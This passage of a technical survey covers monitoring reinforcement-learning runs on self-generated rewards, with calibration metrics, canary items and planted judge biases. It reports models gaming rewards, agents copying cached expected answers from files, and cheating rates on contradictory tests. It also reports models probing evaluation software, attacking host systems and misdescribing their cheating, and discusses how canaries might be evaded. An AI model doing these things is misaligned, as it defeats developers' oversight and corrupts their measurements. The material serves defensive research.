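| 4 | 0.7 | right | 0.7 | 1.0 | right | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | right | 0.5 | 0.9 | right | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.4 | right | 0.4 | 0.8 | right | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.1 |

To compute ECE, we group the problems by share into four ranges of equal width. At the early checkpoint, problems 5 to 8 have an average share of 0.45 and half their majority answers are right, so their error is 0.05. The error is 0.30 for problems 3 and 4 and 0.10 for problems 1 and 2. Weighting by group size gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.125. At the late checkpoint, all eight problems fall in the top group, so ECE is 0.925 − 0.75 = 0.175.

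| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vote share | 0.625 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of a single sample | 0.575 | 0.738 |
| ECE | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.188 |
| Mean over-confidence | −0.125 | 0.175 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.188 |

Single-sample accuracy is 16 points higher at the late checkpoint, and the majority answers are as accurate as before. But ECE, the Brier score and the gap have all risen, and the model has gone from under-confident to over-confident.

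ECE hides that change of direction because it ignores the sign of each error. Chance also inflates it on small sets. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 174 problems evenly over ten groups, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.08, because the groups' random errors add up instead of cancelling. Its mean over-confidence would average zero, with a standard error of about 0.03. But mean over-confidence can miss errors that cancel, such as too much confidence on hard problems and too little on easy ones, so it is best to read the two measures together.

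### Vote share against the majority answer and against a single sample

Using vote share as confidence is standard. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses per question, took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, and checked whether that answer was right. Under the majority-vote reward, the same share is the mean reward for the question. The gap and mean over-confidence therefore start from the same number and subtract different accuracies:

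$$\text{gap} = \text{mean vote share} - \text{accuracy of a single sample},$$

$$\text{mean over-confidence} = \text{mean vote share} - \text{accuracy of the majority answer}.$$

The accuracy of the majority answer is the same as label accuracy. The gap always equals mean over-confidence plus the advantage of voting, which is how much more often the majority is right than a single sample. In the example, that advantage shrinks from 0.175 to 0.0125 as the samples come to agree.

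Unlike the gap, mean over-confidence can be negative. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoning step by step on grade-school mathematics were under-confident. The models' most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. Vote training can help most in this case, because raising that answer's share of the vote makes single samples more accurate.

If training only sharpens the existing majorities, mean over-confidence must rise. In the earlier example of 32 problems with 24 correct votes, it would rise from −0.05 to 0.25 even if training worked exactly as intended. Wilson and colleagues found that vote training mainly sharpens single samples, while training on trusted answers ends with more accurate majority answers on held-out problems. We should therefore expect even a healthy vote-trained run to drift towards over-confidence.

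Once every vote is unanimous, confidence is 1 on every problem. ECE, the Brier score and mean over-confidence then all equal 1 minus accuracy, so plotting them alongside accuracy gives a developer no additional information.

The number of samples also affects measured confidence, because chance inflates the winning answer's share of the vote, especially when there are few samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true confidence is 0.5, but the winning share averages 0.64 with eight samples and 0.56 with 50. Comparing checkpoints measured with different numbers of samples would therefore show a change in calibration even if nothing had changed.

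### Does self-certainty resist exploitation?

Self-certainty isn't a percentage, so researchers usually test whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. The Mann–Whitney test does this by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer has the higher score. A result of 50 percent means the score is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

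Zhao and colleagues applied this test to answers on MATH500. They compared Intuitor, their method of training on self-certainty, with training on trusted answers. Both raised self-certainty overall. The Intuitor model separated its right and wrong answers best, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which copy of the model computes the reward. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model scored every answer. Around update 100, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its self-certainty reward went up, its responses became much longer and its validation accuracy collapsed. In the other run, the current model scored its own answers, and training stayed stable. They conclude that a scorer that changes with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

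In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept Zhao and colleagues' settings but trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 MATH problems for 300 steps, or about six passes, using self-certainty, token entropy and trajectory entropy as rewards in separate runs. Accuracy rose sharply in the first pass under all three rewards, then fell, first with token entropy, next with trajectory entropy and last with self-certainty. Self-certainty itself stayed high. By the end, the self-certainty model's accuracy had dropped from 68.6 percent before training to 1.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 57.8 to 12.4 percent on MATH500.

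The two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues used 128 problems per update in their main runs, so one pass took about 59 updates, and in *PRISM* accuracy was still improving during the first pass. In the longer run, the model eventually arrived at much the same exploit as with the frozen scorer, appending new, unrelated questions to its answers. Updating the scorer seems to have delayed the exploit without removing the incentive for it.

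Ghimire and colleagues also report almost no correlation between average reward and accuracy, calculated over a moving window during training. This is weaker evidence than the curves themselves, because the correlation is mostly noise when neither quantity changes much within a window. Zhao and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones at a given checkpoint. It can do that even if its average doesn't show whether the model is improving.

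The two groups disagree about whether self-certainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Ghimire and colleagues also ran the Mann–Whitney test on MATH500, and concluded that self-certainty can't be relied on for this. The groups may disagree partly because they apply different standards, since a difference can be statistically clear over 500 answers and still be too small to tell which ones are right.

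Neither test quite matches what the training uses, because both pool answers to different problems, while GRPO compares only answers to the same problem. If a model gave every answer to an easy problem a score of 20 and every answer to a hard one a score of 15, the pooled test could show perfect separation, but the reward would contribute nothing to the update.

Accuracy can collapse even within a single pass through the training data. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with the Intuitor reward, using 64 problems per step. Validation accuracy fell from 73.4 percent at step 30 to zero at step 80, before the first pass ended at step 115. Over the same 50 steps, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5.

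Lu and colleagues then gave equal rewards to the two most self-certain of eight answers and none to the rest, so only the order of the scores mattered. Accuracy peaked at 75.9 percent at step 20 and ended at 6.1 percent, so the ranking alone was enough to ruin the model. Randomly discarding 40 percent of the answers slowed the decline, but accuracy still ended at 15.1 percent. They ran each setting only once. Their proposed method, which compares answers at ten levels of certainty instead of by one average, kept much more of the early gain.

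An alarm on self-certainty would be hard to set because the normal level and the size of a dangerous rise both depend on the model. In Jin and colleagues' code runs, self-certainty began at 23.8 and reached between 30.6 and 36.2 under the confidence rewards without better problem-solving, compared with 24.5 with real test cases. In Lu and colleagues' Llama model, it rose only from 33.3 to 36.0 between steps 20 and 40 of a run in which accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy can also improve without a rise in self-certainty. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), supervised training improved accuracy while self-certainty stayed flat, and Intuitor ended with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

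A fall in held-out accuracy can be hard to interpret because accuracy may rise on another set. In *PRISM*, the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 61.4 to 69.8 percent on MATH500 after Intuitor training on DAPO but dropped from 57.1 to 46.6 percent on GSM8K. A developer who checked only one of these sets would have missed either the gain or the loss.

### Training on trusted answers can cost calibration too

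Calibration can get worse for reasons other than a faulty self-generated reward, which makes it less useful as an alarm. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and training on human feedback both hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves. Reinforcement learning on trusted answers can also hurt it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with the answer key as the reward. The model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of over-confidence, which counts only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Average accuracy over five tests also rose, from 49.0 to 60.4 percent, so an alarm on either confidence or over-confidence might have stopped a successful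 run.

Whether over-confidence rose or fell during training depended on how it was measured. Expected calibration error (ECE) on the same five tests fell from 0.311 to 0.248, so calibration improved by that measure. When Ma and colleagues instead asked the models to state their confidence in words, over-confidence also fell, from 0.426 to 0.363.

The published figures are also inconsistent with the formulas. The over-confidence formula leaves out some of the terms in ECE and adds none, so over-confidence can't be larger than ECE. Yet the trained model has an over-confidence of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248, so at least one of them must have been calculated differently. The direction of the change is probably more trustworthy than its size.

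In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show more clearly what happens to stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Average accuracy, other sets | Average ECE, other sets |
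|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With a reward for correctness alone, calibration improved on HotpotQA but worsened on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. A calibration alarm on those datasets would have detected a problem that accuracy didn't show.

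The second row also shows the same pattern as the unanimous votes. In both cases the ECE is 1 minus the accuracy, 0.37 at 63 percent accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9 percent, and the Brier scores are the same two numbers. The model was evidently stating close to 100 percent confidence in nearly every answer, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration had improved on HotpotQA only because accuracy had improved.

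A model can also stay well calibrated while its accuracy falls. If confidence and accuracy both drop from 80 to 50 percent, ECE and mean over-confidence stay at zero, but the Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.25 because it penalizes uncertainty as well as miscalibration. Self-generated rewards rarely lower confidence, but a reward for calibration can.

For these reasons, an alarm based on calibration alone is hard to defend. It is more useful to split a change in mean over-confidence into the change in vote share and the change in label accuracy. In the eight-problem example, the rise of 0.30 comes entirely from the vote share, which vote training is supposed to raise. If it had come from majority answers becoming wrong, label accuracy would have fallen, which is a reason to stop training.

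Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some problems falls. Between the early and late checkpoints, the share of correct samples drops from 0.3 to 0.1 on problem 6 and from 0.2 to 0.1 on problem 8. A developer who cares about such problems might therefore go back to the early checkpoint, even though the late one scores better on average.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani and colleagues' third row comes from a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence $q$ after its answer. With $c$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

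$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big].$$

This is greatest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Honest confidence therefore gives the highest expected reward for any given answer, and answers more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward.

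Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily against the reward for correctness can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is $-p(1-p)$. This is highest, at zero, when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns as much as a perfect one. If the penalty counts double relative to the reward for correctness, the best expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is between zero and one half, so on those questions the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

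Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models can lose accuracy when trained on calibration rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four of their datasets. With the double penalty, the effect varied with the questions. On their modified version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 53.0 percent on easy questions and 9.6 percent on hard ones, compared with 62.7 and 21.0 percent when the model was trained on correctness alone. Accuracy hardly changed on one mathematics dataset but fell almost to zero on a more difficult one. Some of the answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

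A model that always answers "Unknown" with zero confidence scores perfectly on every calibration measure, with an ECE, Brier score and mean over-confidence of zero. A developer who had replaced the accuracy check with a calibration check would therefore not have seen that the model answered no questions.

The equal weighting in RLCR avoids this incentive, and in Tan and colleagues' runs it generally kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone. Ma and colleagues are more critical. On AIME 2024, their RLCR model was right 32.8 percent of the time, against 40.0 percent for ordinary training, when both models had to state a confidence. That is a difference of only about two problems on a 30-problem exam, and the averages over all five tests were 56.5 and 57.4 percent. Ma and colleagues also prove that, for an over-confident model, the update that raises accuracy conflicts with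 the one that improves calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best final result, not the training steps that lead to it.

One method gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, and applies each reward only to its own tokens. It averaged 60.8 percent accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does not use stated confidence. It rewards the model when agreement among its samples tracks correctness, which makes vote share a training target.

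After training that rewards calibration, good calibration on the training problems is no longer independent evidence that the model's stated confidence is reliable. Calibration on other material is still informative. Damani and colleagues report an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other six sets, so a developer who measured only HotpotQA would have badly overestimated how far to trust the model's stated confidence.

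These methods also need trusted answers, which pseudo-labels can't replace. With pseudo-labels, the confidence that maximised the reward would be the probability of matching the vote, so a model that answered 1 to every problem would be rewarded for full confidence even when 1 was wrong.

A less demanding option is to calibrate a separate judge, which Agnihotri and Kapoor did with about a hundred labels. On the answers their model produced during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074, half that of a conventional judge built on the same underlying model. But on their hard training problems its ECE was at least 0.11, because the gap there was 0.11. So although a hundred labels can calibrate a judge for one mix of problems, checking whether the calibration still holds on a harder mix requires labels from that mix.

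## Canary items and planted flaws as tests of the alarm

Held-out accuracy can stay high through a real decline if the model has copied the trusted answers or the scoring program accepts answers it should reject. Developers can test for both faults with items whose correct score they already know. They can also plant a known flaw in the reward and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

### A period that no honest reviewer would flag

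A *canary item* is a test item that honest work should fail, so a pass signals a fault. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes finding one by accident in a commercial system for reviewing contracts and code. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, without changing either model's parameters, and the system kept the versions that scored best. One of the 47 cases in a contract suite had a faulty stored answer, so the reviewer could pass only by flagging a single period in a standard opening clause as a fatal violation.

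In early runs, the agents could read files on the machine, including cached results that contained the expected answers. Some agents found these files and copied the answer for the current case word for word. Those runs scored 47 out of 47. Without file access or cached results, the same agent scored 32 out of 47 (68.1 percent). The perfect runs had passed even the case about the period, which revealed the copying. On five other suites, runs with access to the cached answers also scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent.

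A canary adds most where honest scores are already high. On the 47-case suite, a perfect score is suspicious even without a canary, because an honest agent that passed each case independently with a probability of 0.681 would pass all 47 about once in 70 million attempts. On the smallest suite, the clean run passed eight of nine cases, so by the same calculation an honest agent would get a perfect score about one time in three.

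Wahi later planted canaries deliberately, and a perfect score on the suite triggered an audit before the system accepted any result. Watching the canary itself seems safer, because an agent that copied 46 answers and garbled one would avoid the audit. Over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the measured pass rate, and only one involved a canary. Ordinary testing caught more problems than the canary, which was a low-effort guard against a rare event.

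### Keeping the wrong answers out of the reward

A wrong stored answer does damage if the system learns from it. In another of Wahi's suites, a data-loading bug marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The reviewer correctly flagged the omission, the scoring counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's instructions. A canary in the optimised set would likewise push the system towards wrong answers. Wahi therefore recommends reporting canaries separately from ordinary accuracy. They should also stay out of the reward.

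Canaries are easy to use with a self-generated reward because it uses no stored answers. They belong in the held-out set. For example, a developer could add a problem whose true answer is 15 but store 8,417 as the answer. If the model answers 8,417, it has probably had access to the answer file. If it answers 15 and the grading program records a pass, the program is broken.

A scoring fault of this kind occurred in Wahi's code-review suite when the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the ruined version. Only a human audit caught the fault. A similar precaution for a mathematics check is to submit an empty answer and a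 nonsensical one before each test and confirm that the program rejects both.

In machine learning, "canary" can also mean a secret string that researchers plant in training data. They later test whether the model can reproduce it, which would show that the model has memorised the data. A canary with a wrong stored answer does not test for such memorisation. If a model has memorised a problem and its true answer, 15, from a website, it will give that answer and fail the canary, as it should, even though its score on ordinary items is inflated.

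### An honest wrong vote trips no canary

Canaries also miss the failure that matters most with self-generated rewards. In the eight-sample example, where training leads all eight samples to give the wrong answer 12, the model hasn't seen the answer file, and the scoring program correctly marks 12 as wrong. When this happens across hundreds of problems, accuracy collapses, but the model still fails every canary item, as it should. Those failures are evidence that the accuracy measurement is sound, but not that accuracy is holding up.

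One exception is a canary with a stored answer of 1, which would have gone off in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run because the model ended up answering 1 to everything. The failure was real, but the alarm would have led the developer to look for a leak.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the canary idea to programming by changing the tests of existing tasks so that they contradict the written descriptions. A description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. No program can satisfy both, so a model that passes must have violated the description, perhaps with a special case for 7. The share of impossible tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate. For five leading models of 2025, this rate ranged from 39 to 76 percent in one set of tasks, and *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models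 generally cheated more.

A pass here differs from a pass on Wahi's canary because it need not involve a leak. The agent may have worked from tests it was allowed to read. It followed the tests over the description, perhaps because it took the tests to be the real requirement. The cheating rate measures the model's behavior regardless of its reasons.

A canary does not depend on the model's own explanation of what it did, which can be unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, after they had attempted to cheat. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

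### Coincidences, and models that spot the canary

An honest model can pass a canary item by coincidence, because the item is ambiguous, or because of an unrelated scoring bug. Wahi therefore treats a pass as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating. A coincidental pass becomes more likely as a developer repeats the test. If an honest model gives the stored wrong answer once in 1,000 samples, eight samples at each of 20 checks will produce at least one match about 15 percent of the time.

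Using several canaries helps distinguish a leak from chance matches. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1 percent chance of being matched without a leak at any check. If the matches are independent, three or more will occur by chance in only about 0.01 percent of checks, whereas a model copying from a leaked answer file would match nearly all ten. The stored answers should not be common mistakes, because vote training can make a common mistake unanimous and set off the canary without a leak.

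The opposite problem is a model that recognises the canary and fails it on purpose. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking the system hosting the model and probing the evaluation software for answers. A model that probes the evaluation software is already acting on the fact that it is being tested. That doesn't show it can pick out a canary, but looking for stored answers is evidently not limited to one badly isolated system.

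Wahi writes that the agent cannot distinguish canaries from real cases. This is true of the question, but an agent that has opened the answer file can also see the stored answer, which looks absurd because it requires flagging a period. Wahi concedes that a selective exploit could avoid the canary but reports no such case. In the recorded example, the agent announced that it would output the expected string.

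A less absurd wrong answer is harder for the agent to spot. If the stored answer to a difficult problem is 57 instead of 75, the agent would have to solve the problem to know that 57 is wrong. But an honest model is also more likely to arrive at 57 by mistake, so the developer should first sample the starting model many times and avoid any answer it gives.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Canaries test the scoring, but they can't show whether an alarm sounds at the right time. Testing that requires runs in which the moment of failure is known. The experiments that provide such runs used rewards from a judge model or from program tests, not self-generated rewards. Their step counts therefore don't apply to models trained on their own reward, but some of their findings about alarms do.

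Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL with a deliberate flaw. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for a planted feature, such as a particular word, a friendly closing line, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. If it finds the feature, the response earns a bonus of 0.5:

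$$\text{training reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response has the feature} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average difference between the training reward and the clean score is therefore half the share of responses with the feature. The clean judge's accuracy doesn't affect this difference, because the clean score cancels.

Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which this difference and the feature's share of top-scoring responses each pass a threshold. They tried 12 threshold combinations, with differences of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30 percent. A difference of 0.08 means 16 percent of all responses have the feature. They take the most frequent result as the onset and report the earliest and latest results as a range. This onset marks when the model starts to exploit the flaw, and the quality of its responses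 may start falling at a different step.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, four on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and four on medical questions (HealthBench). The model learned to exploit the planted feature in six of them. They then gave detectors the prompts, responses and total scores, but not the clean scores or the bonus. Their own detector is an agent that reads the training log, runs small analyses and compares early checkpoints with late ones. The simpler monitor examines three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Both used Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model.

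| Run | Onset | Range | Agent's estimate | Distance from onset | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | +4 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, word | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | +16 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | +82 | 283 |
| HealthBench, word | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | −5 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | +7 | no alarm |
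| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | −6 | no alarm |

The agent's estimate was within 16 steps of the onset in five of the six runs. Its estimate for the format run was 82 steps late but still within the range, because this feature spread so gradually that the onset itself is uncertain. The fixed monitor missed three runs and was 146 steps early on another. A version that was also given the total score missed the same three.

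Small samples explain part of this. When 20 percent of responses have the feature, a sample of three will contain no examples about half the time. But in every run except the format one, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of onset, so the monitor's later samples should have contained plenty of examples. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the monitor judged each step in isolation. A medical answer that closes by inviting further questions is suspicious only when most answers end that way and few did 50 steps earlier.

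These distances do not measure how long a live alarm would take, because the agent read the complete log after training had ended and could compare step 90 with much later steps that a live run would not yet have produced. The results also do not give a false-alarm rate, because Wang and colleagues report no detector results for the two runs in which the model ignored the planted feature. Six detections out of six are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

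The agent could also identify when a problem began but mistake its cause. When run on a different model, Qwen3.5-397B, it placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step from the reference, but attributed the self-praise to a format template. A developer who trusted that diagnosis might have fixed the wrong part of the reward, as Verma did by doubling a length limit.

### Would a held-out score have caught it?

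Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on separate benchmarks, which gives a rough idea of what a held-out check could have detected. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the starting model scored 31.7, and the three models that had learned to exploit a planted feature on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3. Comparing these scores with the starting model's would have revealed a decline in each case.

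On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8. The self-praising model fell to 36.1, but the other two rose slightly to 43.2 and 44.4, so an alarm that compared them only with the starting model would not have gone off. The loss is clear when they are compared with a model trained without the planted bias, which scored 47.4. A held-out score can show that a model has become worse, but not how much better it would have been with a sound reward.

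The kind of flaw may also affect how early a model starts to exploit it. In both datasets, features that were already more common in good responses took off sooner. On VerInstruct, the favoured word was slightly more common in successful responses and took off at step 116, while self-praise was less common in them and took off at step 478. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were three runs per dataset. But a flaw that rewards a feature already common in good responses would be hard to notice, because at first the feature does accompany better work.

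### The same recipe fails at different times

CHERRL dates the onset within a single run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs under 33 training recipes, so they could see how much the onset varies. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a known loophole. In most runs, a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by writing its own weaker test function. In the others, it only had to pass the few examples printed in the problem, so it could store their answers. The researchers used hidden tests to identify the real solutions.

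Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the samples exploit the loophole. CHERRL places onset earlier, when the feature can appear in as few as 16 percent of responses.

Deng and colleagues ran the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, using different random seeds. They split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and compared the median onsets, repeating this for 100 random splits. The two medians differed by 23.5 percent on average, and by 44.5 percent for the most variable recipe. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, showed no difference. They record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches the threshold, so most runs under that recipe probably never reached it. Without that recipe, the average difference is about 27 percent.

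The median onset of five runs varies less than the onset of a single run. If onsets were roughly normally distributed, a difference of this size would imply a standard deviation of around 40 percent of the typical value for a single run's onset. With a typical onset at step 200, about one run in six would then fail before step 120. Even if one run of a recipe was safe up to step 150, a developer can't skip the checks before that step in the next run.

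Models found the loophole sooner when training used more samples per problem, just as larger votes hastened the collapse in He and colleagues' runs. Putting easy problems first also made the onset earlier. The onset came 96.6 percent later on average with four problem orders designed to delay it than with four standard orders. How often the starting model used the loophole did not determine how soon the loophole took over.

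Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts some of this variation. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else, and it learns how each sampled outcome shifts those probabilities on all the problems. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and then predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3 percent. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours together, while one run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator needs labelled outcomes from the reference runs and predicts a range of onset times, so it could help choose between recipes but can't replace checks during the run.

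### How often to check

If the onset is this unpredictable, the schedule of checks should depend on how fast a failure develops once it starts. In CHERRL, the planted word on HealthBench went from 20 percent of top-scoring responses at step 93 to 60 percent at step 111. A developer checking every 50 steps could find the word almost absent at one check and in most top-scoring responses at the next. The format feature took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, so checking that run every 10 steps would have added little except more chances of a false alarm.

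A rule that requires two bad checks in a row takes between one and two intervals to react once a decline is large enough to detect, or 50 to 100 steps if checks run every 50 steps. To limit the damage from a late alarm, developers can save checkpoints more often than they test them, say every 10 steps, and test the ones in between only after an alarm. Wang and colleagues' agent used the same narrowing search, which concentrates the labelled tests where something seems to have changed.

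After the first few checks, the interval between them can grow if accuracy has been steady and a late alarm would waste only an acceptable amount of computing. That an earlier run of the same recipe finished without failing is not enough reason alone to lengthen it.

### Two judges every twenty steps

For medical advice or explanations of research, there may be no answer key. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge instead. They trained models on rubrics, which list criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4o mini decided which criteria each response met. Every 20 training steps, the current model answered a separate set of prompts, and both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training response.

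With Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

A second judge isn't a grounded check, since it may have biases of its own. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias cannot explain the divergence. Let $Q$ be the true average quality, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be constant errors:

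$$J_1 = Q + c_1, \qquad J_2 = Q + c_2.$$

Both scores change by the same amount as $Q$, so if $Q$ falls by five points, both fall by five points. The errors affect the distance between the curves, but they can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The curves still move in the same direction if a judge stretches or compresses the scale by a fixed positive factor.

But a judge's average error can change during a run even if the judge applies the same rules throughout. Suppose the training judge adds 10 points to any answer written as a bulleted template, and the stronger judge deducts 20. The training judge's average error then changes as the model uses the template more often.

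| | Answers using the template | True quality | Training judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| Late, quality unchanged | 90% | 50 | 59 | 32 |
| Late, quality improved | 90% | 56 | 65 | 38 |

In both late cases the curves diverge just as they did in the real runs, although the true quality hasn't fallen. The reverse error is also possible. If both judges added 10 points for the template, both curves would rise from 51 to 54 while the true quality fell from 50 to 45, and no alarm would sound.

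Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence alone can't rule out errors that change with the model, so they looked for other evidence. Late in training, the ordinary model relied on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in its science runs every late answer hit the length limit. This evidence is persuasive because it doesn't depend on either judge's scores. Their breakdown by criterion is weaker support because it uses the stronger judge to establish which criteria a response really met. Having people grade a sample of answers from the peak and from the end would be a more direct test.

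To counter this, they left out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always earned reward. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions with the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points when they dropped about half the criteria, and by 21.5 points when they dropped none. The best checkpoints were closer, at 69.8 and 67.5 percent, so choosing a checkpoint near the peak would have prevented more of the loss than changing the reward did.

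Style can affect measured accuracy even in mathematics, where the risk seems lower because a program compares final answers. The program has to find the final answer first, so if training changes where the model writes it or how it formats a fraction, measured accuracy can fall while the mathematics stays the same. When an alarm goes off, it is worth reading some of the rejected answers before abandoning the run.

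### A planted flaw for a vote-trained model

CHERRL's method would also work with a self-generated reward. A developer could run a short trial with the majority-vote reward and add 0.5 whenever the final answer is 1. Suppose that, on a hard problem, 30 percent of the samples give the majority answer and 10 percent give the answer 1. The majority answer earns a reward of 1, the answer 1 earns 0.5 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.35. Because the answer 1 earns 0.15 more than the average, training makes it more likely, and if it becomes the majority answer, it earns 1.5.

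The developer knows which samples received the bonus, so they can use the log to find the step at which the answer 1 begins to spread. The alarm's actual delay is the number of steps from then until the held-out alarm goes off, provided the alarm uses only information available at the time. A second trial without the bonus can reveal false alarms, though the model may collapse in that trial too. Onset times vary so much by chance that each trial needs several random seeds.

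The strength of the bonus determines how hard the test is. On HealthBench, Wang and colleagues found that the planted word took off at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. An alarm that catches a strong bonus may still be too slow for a weak one. A fixed bonus is also simpler than a natural collapse, in which the vote changes the model's reward. Passing this test is therefore a minimum requirement for an alarm and doesn't guarantee that it will catch a natural collapse in time.

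## Putting known answers into the reward

Even an alarm that passes every test doesn't fix the reward, and a run restarted with the same reward has the same incentive to exploit it. Trusted answers are hard to obtain, so it may be better to use them to correct the reward than to monitor it, though the evidence for this is mixed. Known answers on 1 percent of the training prompts were enough to prevent a collapse in one experiment, but known answers on a random 20 percent made almost no difference in another.

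### A judge that says yes to 12

Rentschler and Roberts report the 1 percent result. In their setup, the model grades itself, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". Across six trials on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this brought Qwen3-4B-Base to over 90 percent accuracy, close to that of runs trained on the answer key.

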